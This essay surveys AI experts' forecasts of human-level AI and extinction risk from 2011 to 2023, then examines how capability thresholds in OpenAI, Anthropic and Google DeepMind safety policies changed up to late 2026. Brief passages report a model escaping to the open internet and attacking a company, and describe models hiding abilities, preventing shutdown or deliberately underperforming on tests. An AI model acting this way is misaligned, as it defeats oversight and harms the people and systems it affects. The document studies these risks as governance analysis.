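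According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 experts and asked them to assume that no catastrophe would halt progress. Twenty gave full answers about timing, and their median dates for human-level AI were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

The median of 2035 does not show the split between the first seven people in this table, who worked on AGI or had written about it, and the other five, who worked elsewhere in AI.

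| Interviewee | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Eray Özkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
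| Michael Littman | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Tim Finin | in 20 years | in 100 years | in 200 years |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

All seven in the AGI group gave a 50% date of 2032 or earlier, and the other five gave 2050 or later. The median of the twelve dates is 2031. If two of the seven had ignored Kruel's email and two more people like Rohrer had answered it, the median would have been about 2051.

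Who answered therefore matters a lot, and Kruel didn't choose people systematically. He wrote to well-cited researchers, people with Wikipedia pages, authors he found by searching for technical terms, and anyone LessWrong readers suggested. He approached Demski because a reader had named Demski as someone to be afraid of. Marvin Minsky never replied. At least eleven others declined or didn't want their names published. One of them thought AI was stuck until someone "comparable to Newton or Einstein" made a breakthrough, much as McCarthy had thought in 1972. Readers' comments may also have discouraged people from taking part. After seeing them, one expert wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," and another joked about withdrawing.

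Some of the dates were also less considered than they look. Littman, who studies how machines learn from rewards, explained his 2050 date in the comments on *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. The time needed to solve a certain hard logic problem grows as *c*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of variables, and researchers had kept finding methods with a smaller *c*. Littman once extrapolated their progress and found that *c* would fall below 1 in 2050. He called this fun to think about but didn't put much stake in it. He had run a similar survey of his colleagues in 2001 and thought people could learn more from such surveys about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

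### Complaints about the question

Kruel first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", and many experts objected to the phrase. Peter Bentley of University College London called it largely meaningless and wished the field were on track to build "something as clever as a frog". Pat Hayes, a longtime researcher in knowledge representation, thought it made no sense to speak of levels, because machines were already far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

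Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, replaced Kruel's question with one he could answer, which was when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He based this on the "employment test" he had proposed some years earlier, which measures how many human jobs machines can do. One reader pointed out that the result still depends on how jobs are counted, because a rare trade and a common one could carry the same weight.

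Kruel then changed his wording to ask about AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and later added "or better, perhaps unevenly" at a reader's suggestion. A commenter on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, the third group of interviews, thought that dropping "human-level" had improved the answers a lot. But because of the change, the medians combine answers to at least three questions, counting Nilsson's.

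The wording caused a more serious problem when Kruel asked about safety. He first asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI "provably friendly" before trying to build AGI. Many experts answered only the part about proof. Franklin wrote that "Proofs occur only in mathematics." Wang asked what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Someone can agree with Franklin and Wang and still want safety research, so these answers are poor evidence that experts thought the research unimportant. Kruel eventually dropped the mention of proof and asked how important it was to research the risks.

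### The milestones

Kruel also asked many of the others the question Legg had answered about a five-year milestone. About half of those who replied refused to name one. Hayes said there were no milestones in AI, and Demski said such predictions had mostly been wrong. Nilsson didn't think any single milestone would be enough, though he thought Geoffrey Hinton and Ng were on the right track with their work on layered networks that learn. His reply came a few months before that approach began to dominate the field.

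Five people did suggest something, besides Legg with his game-playing machine:

| Interviewee | Milestone | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hector Levesque | "Reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year old" | yes |
| Tim Finin | a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test | in short tests |
| Donald Loveland | a program that wins at *Jeopardy!* purely by learning | in ability, though not in a televised match |
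| Leo Pape | robots that beat professional footballers | no |
| Michael Littman | "Slightly subhuman intelligence?" | too vague to judge |

Three of the five are tests of language or knowledge, and AI has done best on those. Language models scored above the human baseline on a standard set of reading and reasoning tests in early 2021. In 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that people in five-minute text conversations judged one model to be the human 73% of the time. Loveland was thinking of IBM's Watson, which had just won *Jeopardy!* with many hand-built components. Language models, which learn from text instead, can answer such questions very well.

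If AI met Levesque's milestone in 2021, human-level AI was due by 2026. That was about right for mathematics and programming, where AI now matches or beats most people who do the work, but people still disagree about science as a whole. Levesque also devised the Winograd schemas, which a panellist later named to Yudkowsky as safely out of AI's reach. Programs got about 90% of them right by 2019, and nobody took that to mean AGI was five years away.

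Littman's answer reflected his view that human intelligence consists of many interacting layers, and that getting each of the last few right would improve the whole only slightly. He expected the final five years to be "pretty boring", like a child's development between 12 and 17. If he was right, people waiting for an impressive event would see the least change when they most needed warning. Rohrer's answer would have been more useful for planning. His milestone was a robot that learns from experience in a complex, unstructured place, which he thought might mean that human-level AI was twenty years away. Kruel left the milestone question out of his final list.

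### What they thought of the danger

AI Impacts concluded that most of the interviewees found human extinction from AI implausible. Hayes put the chance at "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world. Rohrer gave less than 1%, Finin 0.1%, and Nilsson 0.01% for the current century. Their reasons were of several kinds:

- AI is a tool without wishes of its own. Hayes compared a superintelligent machine to an unworldly scholar who only answers questions.
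- People could stop it. William Uther, a machine-learning researcher, thought an "off" switch would deal with most such problems. Anderson imagined ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI unplugging the newest one.
- It couldn't improve itself quickly. Littman argued that intelligence comes from trying things in the world, which takes time however clever the machine is.
- It was too far away. David Plaisted was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but found AI's problems so hard that he wasn't worried himself.

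LessWrong readers replied to several of these. Uther expected AI to go wrong more like the sorcerer's apprentice than like the Terminator, and found this less worrying because the AI wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. One reader thought Uther had the right comparison but hadn't considered how badly such an accident could end. That is a fair reply, since the apprentice couldn't stop what he had started. Another reader, answering Littman, argued that a dangerous machine wouldn't need every layer of a human mind, because being very good at physics and engineering might be enough.

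Even Nilsson's 0.01% chance of extinction comes to 700,000 expected deaths among the seven billion people then alive. Franklin called the chance of extinction tiny, but said the harm would be so great that he found the expected loss hard to estimate.

A few interviewees were much less reassuring. Michael Dyer of UCLA was certain that people would lose their dominance to machines, and thought people would survive only if the machines chose to keep some of them. Loveland put the chance of eventual human extinction at 95%, because he expected artificial minds to replace people through a kind of evolution, but he thought people were safe for the rest of the century.

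The interviews also show, as Michie's poll could not, that researchers' timelines were only loosely connected to how much they worried. Anderson expected human-level AI by 2026 and put the risk of extinction at 0.00%. Loosemore expected it by 2020 and thought a rapid rise to superhuman ability was nearly certain. He considered safety essential but "not a difficult task at all". Korb, who gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2200, called the study of the risks "the key issue in the ethics of AI" and said research might have to stop if nobody could make a good case for its safety.

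Nilsson wanted a little more money for safety work immediately and "vastly" more as AGI came closer. But he also gave a 50% chance that AI would become vastly superhuman within days of being able to do 80% of jobs, and a 90% chance within five years. The largest spending would therefore have to come well before AI reached that point, and he gave no milestone to show when that should be. Orseau expected people to think hard about the consequences once someone demonstrated a weak AGI and most researchers accepted it as one. Demski wanted moderately more spending on safety straight away, because almost nobody was working on it.

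### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Kruel's interviews are most useful for showing why people held their views. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried to measure how common those views were. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short anonymous questionnaire to four groups, and 170 of the 549 people replied. To avoid problems with the term "human-level", they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that could carry out most professions at least as well as an ordinary person.

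| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that level | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
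| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The overall figures are weighted towards the AGI researchers, who supplied 42% of the replies and had the shortest timelines. They had also just attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom hosted. But the most-cited authors, who had no such connection, expected this level of AI only ten years later than the AGI researchers did, and still saw about a one in five chance that it would be bad for humanity. On average, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, far above most of the figures that Kruel had collected. Kruel's interviewees had to think of a number and put their names to it, whereas Müller and Bostrom's respondents were anonymous and had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have made it harder to leave the worst one at zero.

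The poll probably missed some of the strongest sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who hadn't replied, but only three then did, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. The median dates also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did when asked for a year with a 90% chance. The median for that question was 2075, and including them would make it later.

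Respondents complained about the wording again. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Rolf Pfeifer wrote that the whole landscape of professions would change before such AI arrived. Tom Ziemke objected that people who didn't believe in such AI had to assume it anyway to answer the last two questions. An older poll that Müller and Bostrom reprinted shows how much wording can matter. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, 41% of voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. On the same day, only 21% said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

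Some leading researchers already expressed unease in their comments. Selman found recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning". Stuart Russell wrote that it was "time to grow up" and that the field needed to take itself seriously.

### The dispute of 2015 and 2016

By 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all warned about AI, and people on both sides tried to show that AI experts agreed with them. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) describes an article in which Ramez Naam pointed out that none of the three was an AI expert and turned to Littman and three of his peers. Littman said that predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on people were "simply not realistic." The same month, the blogger Scott Alexander published a list of eminent researchers who took the risk seriously. Krakovna (2015) recommended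 the list in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

Neither list shows how common a view was, because both writers chose whom to include. Alexander noticed that the two sides recommended nearly the same thing. Both said that nobody should panic and that a few bright people could start on the problem, though the worried side put more emphasis on starting. That was close to what Uther had told Kruel, and to what the AAAI panel had recommended in 2009.

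Ng made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars in this period. Russell replied that nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, but companies were spending a great deal of money on making AI as capable as possible. He suggested that a closer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. He also made the point about lead times that he later illustrated with an asteroid.

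In March 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had AAAI send a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, the society's most distinguished members, asking when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted the last two groups, 92.5% of respondents, as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also criticised Müller and Bostrom for drawing so few of their respondents from the most-cited authors.

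Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about a date. A person can think superintelligence is more than 25 years away and still worry about it. Russell was one of the fellows who had given that answer.

They were right, and the two polls don't conflict. The typical most-cited author in Müller and Bostrom's poll expected high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and saw an even chance of superintelligence by 2080. If asked Etzioni's question in 2016, that person would have chosen "more than 25 years" and still seen about a one in five chance of a bad result. Etzioni's survey is decent evidence that leading researchers didn't expect superintelligence before the 2040s. It can't show whether they were worried. It also can't show how long they thought there was to prepare,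 because one of its answers covered everything from 26 years to many centuries.

Littman hasn't changed his mind. In *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), he says people are in charge and that "Programs are not in charge, they're programs."

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had re-examined Michie's poll, led three much larger surveys. In 2016, she, Dafoe and others contacted everyone who had published at NIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences, in 2015. This avoided hand-picking participants, though only about a fifth of those contacted replied. The team repeated the survey in 2022 with more recent authors and extended it to six conferences and journals in 2023. The 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers to that point, according to the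 Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*.

Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*.

| Survey | Replies | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
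| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI that could do all tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, although the wider range of authors surveyed in 2023 may have contributed. Researchers had been too cautious especially about language. In 2016 their median date for AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones in 2022.

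The gap between the last two columns is larger than any change from one survey to the next. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and may still have been thinking about how hard those jobs are to automate when they answered the general question. People also gave later dates when Grace's team named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. The 2047 estimate therefore depends partly on how the survey phrased its questions.

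Wording also affected answers about the danger. In 2023, the team asked some respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. These answers don't establish whether the true risk is 5% or 10%, but they show that by 2023 a large share of published AI researchers no longer thought the idea ludicrous, as Hayes had.

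Grace's team also asked whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Just under half of respondents said it should in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Support rose by about twenty points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date of human-level AI hardly changed. Support then barely changed between 2022 and 2023, although the expected date moved 13 years earlier.

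## Capability thresholds in company safety policies, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, the companies that build the most capable AI began to write down what they would do once AI reached a dangerous ability. OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its Charter, published that April, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger it suggested was a forecast, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

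The clause turns a timeline into a threshold. It could apply before any system had shown a dangerous ability, and it would give about two years' notice even if the last steps to AGI came suddenly. But a forecast is much harder to check than an ability. Two well-informed forecasters could put the median date for a rival's success at 20 months and 30 months away. By the first estimate, OpenAI should stop competing now, and by the second it can carry on for at least six more months. OpenAI would also have to make the estimate itself, about a rival whose best systems it couldn't examine, and give up its own project if it decided the threshold had been met.

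The clause promising to step aside survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. According to Index.vn, OpenAI left it out of the principles it published in April 2026, in which it acknowledged that it is "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years before. A small laboratory can make such a promise more easily, but if the danger is a race, the promise is more valuable coming from a leading competitor.

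### Abilities instead of dates

Anthropic, Amodei's company, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards tied to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared policies from twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight of them.

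The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- AI could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe.
- AI could replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
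- A company or government relies on AI so heavily, and gives it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be included, a danger must meet five criteria, which The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Each category has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

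Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Before releasing a model that passes a threshold, the company must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and one of its own governance bodies must approve it. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier of "tracked" levels.

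All three companies test indirectly whether a model helps people make a plague, because they can't let people try to make one. They ask the model expert questions, compare the plans of volunteers who do and don't have its help, or give it research tasks that would take a specialist several hours. Tests that resemble the real danger less closely need a wider safety margin.

Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. This resembles the Singularity Institute's one-step-ahead rule and has the same weakness, because the time a step takes can change. A sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, but less than five if progress doubles in speed, so that a year brings two years' growth.

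Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024. In an update on its policy page, the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't confidently predict the buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The new rule required the company to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

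### Acting on doubt in May 2025

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let the company keep a model at ASL-2, the ordinary standard, only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It said that, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. In one trial, volunteers with ordinary internet access averaged 25% on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, while those who could also use the model averaged 63%. Producing a working weapon takes much more than a good plan, but the result made it hard to argue that the model was far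 from the threshold.

The policy put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker safeguards, and when tests are imprecise, where that burden falls matters more than the test results. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. Its test flags 80% of models that have crossed it and 10% of those that haven't. A positive result raises the chance to 67%, and a negative one lowers it to about 5%. A company that strengthens safeguards only when it is 90% sure won't do so after either result, while one that strengthens them unless the chance is below 1% will do so after both. The second company would need three independent negative results before it could keep the weaker safeguards.

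Taking precautions despite the uncertainty was a fairly small burden in this case. ASL-3 meant filters that check requests and answers as people use the model, further monitoring afterwards, and tighter control over access to the files that contain the model. A filter will sometimes block a biology student's harmless question, but the company can adjust it the next week, whereas nobody can recall a stolen model or a released pathogen. The same rule would be much harder to follow if the precaution meant stopping a research programme.

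It also helped that the safeguards already existed. Anthropic had published an outline of them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. If it had started designing them only when the doubt arose, it would have had to hold the model back or release it without them.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the model. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. That reasoning is plausible for this threshold, but a policy written in advance should make it difficult for a company to change a standard shortly before meeting it.

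OpenAI has since faced a similar decision over cyberattacks. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that Critical might require something more severe, such as a way to take deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High. When it assessed a newer model, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

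### The threshold for automated AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research, because such a system could make every other danger arrive sooner. Their definitions differ considerably. The two rows for Google DeepMind follow the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Company | What AI must do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | tighten security |
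| OpenAI, Critical | work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | log and monitor all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test the models' goals, and publish the findings |
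| Google DeepMind, acceleration | have sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | tighten security and write a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | tighten security further and write a safety case |

Anthropic's second route requires the pace of progress to double, so that two years' progress happens in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic compares the new pace both with what it would expect if AI weren't contributing much to the research and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain much of the change, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

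This threshold was hard to define. In February 2026 it was worded as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be easier to meet, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it also decided that the threshold isn't met if AI progress holds steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. For example, a chip shortage might halve the pace of progress and AI tools might restore it. AI would then be responsible for half the progress, but Anthropic reasons that the steady trend may continue. The weakness in this reasoning is that the shortage might end, and progress would then double even if the tools didn't improve further.

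The same event can also cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's. Doubling the pace of AI progress is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up. If the speed-up itself doubled every year, AI progress would reach OpenAI's threshold about sixteen months after Anthropic's. OpenAI's "superhuman research scientist" might arrive earlier, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for recognising one.

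### What the companies weakened and strengthened

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the new version no longer distinguishes low from medium risk and adds research categories, such as whether a model can conceal its abilities or prevent a shutdown. OpenAI also dropped persuasion, which it said didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical level for persuasion had described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief. He agreed that society must also respond to persuasive AI, but didn't think this removed OpenAI's responsibility to do so.

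A new clause about rivals drew more attention. OpenAI had said it would release nothing above medium risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it might now release even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce that it is lowering its requirements, judge that this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but the least careful company could still influence everyone else's standards.

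*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI hasn't specified which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level. The framework therefore calls for a halt until OpenAI does so. This is the strictest requirement in the three policies, though OpenAI could end the halt by writing the standard itself.

Anthropic made its largest policy change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections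 would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Legg made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008. The argument is a good one if the company making it really is more careful than its rivals, but any company that believes it is more careful can use it. GovAI also worried that other companies would now weaken their own policies.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations once it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold. The first is that it has clear evidence no competitor will soon build such a model. The second is that all the competitors who have one, or soon will, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If four rivals each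 had an independent 70% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 24%. In the other 76% of cases, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, which says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. It must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important evidence. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, gained the power to demand reviews and approve the reviewers.

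In September 2025, Google DeepMind usefully extended safety cases for AI research abilities to large-scale use inside the company. A threshold that applies only at release would miss a model that speeds up research for months before any customer sees it. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of the April 2026 version, welcomed its tracked levels and stronger security standard. The assessment found the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement.

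### How near the research threshold is

In October 2025, OpenAI published goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That schedule allows eighteen months to progress from an assistant to a system that can do the research itself.

That step may be hard to anticipate. Suppose an automated intern can finish half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours. This is useful, but if a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, the intern would complete the project without help only about 3% of the time. At a 90% success rate per task, it would do so about 59% of the time. AI agents could therefore save people a lot of time while remaining far from replacing them, and the change from one to the other may be abrupt.

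In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already acted on such doubt by promising reports on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

METR (2026) reviewed the argument that Anthropic made that month. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It said that the evidence in the report didn't show that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before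 it could automate all of it.

By the summer, the main dispute was over the speed-up. Anthropic's August report put it at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

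METR then studied the company more closely, with access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so judging by speed alone, the chance that Anthropic had passed it was roughly even. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and concluded that Anthropic had passed the threshold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

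Under the May 2025 rule, an even chance that Anthropic's models had met the threshold would have been enough to require the safeguards, because nobody could have called the models "sufficiently far" from it. The current policy applies when Anthropic determines that the threshold has been met, so in effect those who want the safeguards must now show that it has.

Soon afterwards, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a document for investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the investor document concerns the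 direction of the company's research.

Relying on expectations can give warning before research accelerates. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In such a case, a threshold based only on observed progress would give warning only after the acceleration. Outside review was also slow. METR's review of the July models came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered, and at twice the old pace, that delay contained more than seven months' worth of progress. But a determination based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how fast it expects them to make the research.

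### Whether a line drawn in advance can hold

A threshold is most useful if a company writes it down before it has a product to sell. Staff then know what to prepare, as they did for ASL-3, and anyone can see when the company changes the threshold. GovAI adds that these policies became a foundation for laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU, so a voluntary promise by one company can lead to legal requirements for others.

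A company has to set a capability threshold when it knows least about the capability. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't warrant those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. Correcting a mistake like this is sensible, but to outsiders it looks the same as changing a threshold because it has become inconvenient. The main protection against changes made for convenience is the published list of changes, with a reason for each, provided somebody reads it.

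Tests also can't show how much further a model's abilities go once it gets nearly everything right. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on every test Anthropic used for automated AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Companies can write longer tasks, but a task that takes a specialist a month is expensive to set and mark, and the next model may arrive before the results do.

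A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. This is a version of Yudkowsky's worry about a system that avoids doing anything its operators would notice and dislike. In tests of ability, a model might deliberately do badly. That would undermine the "cannot rule out" approach too, because several poor results in a row would look like good evidence that the model was far from the threshold.

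The objection that companies judge themselves has the most evidence behind it. The critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold noted that its system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cyberattacks but none for self-improvement, the category closest to the company's own work. METR has much more access to Anthropic, but on the company's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would defeat the threshold's purpose.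 But the redactions leave the public relying on a reviewer that can't show its reasons, which is an argument for giving the full evidence to a government body that can keep secrets.

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No threshold in its policy required the pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Pausing general release protects the public from misuse of the newest models, but doesn't by itself slow the research those models do inside the company, which the threshold was meant to catch.

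## The dispute over timelines and danger in 2025 and 2026

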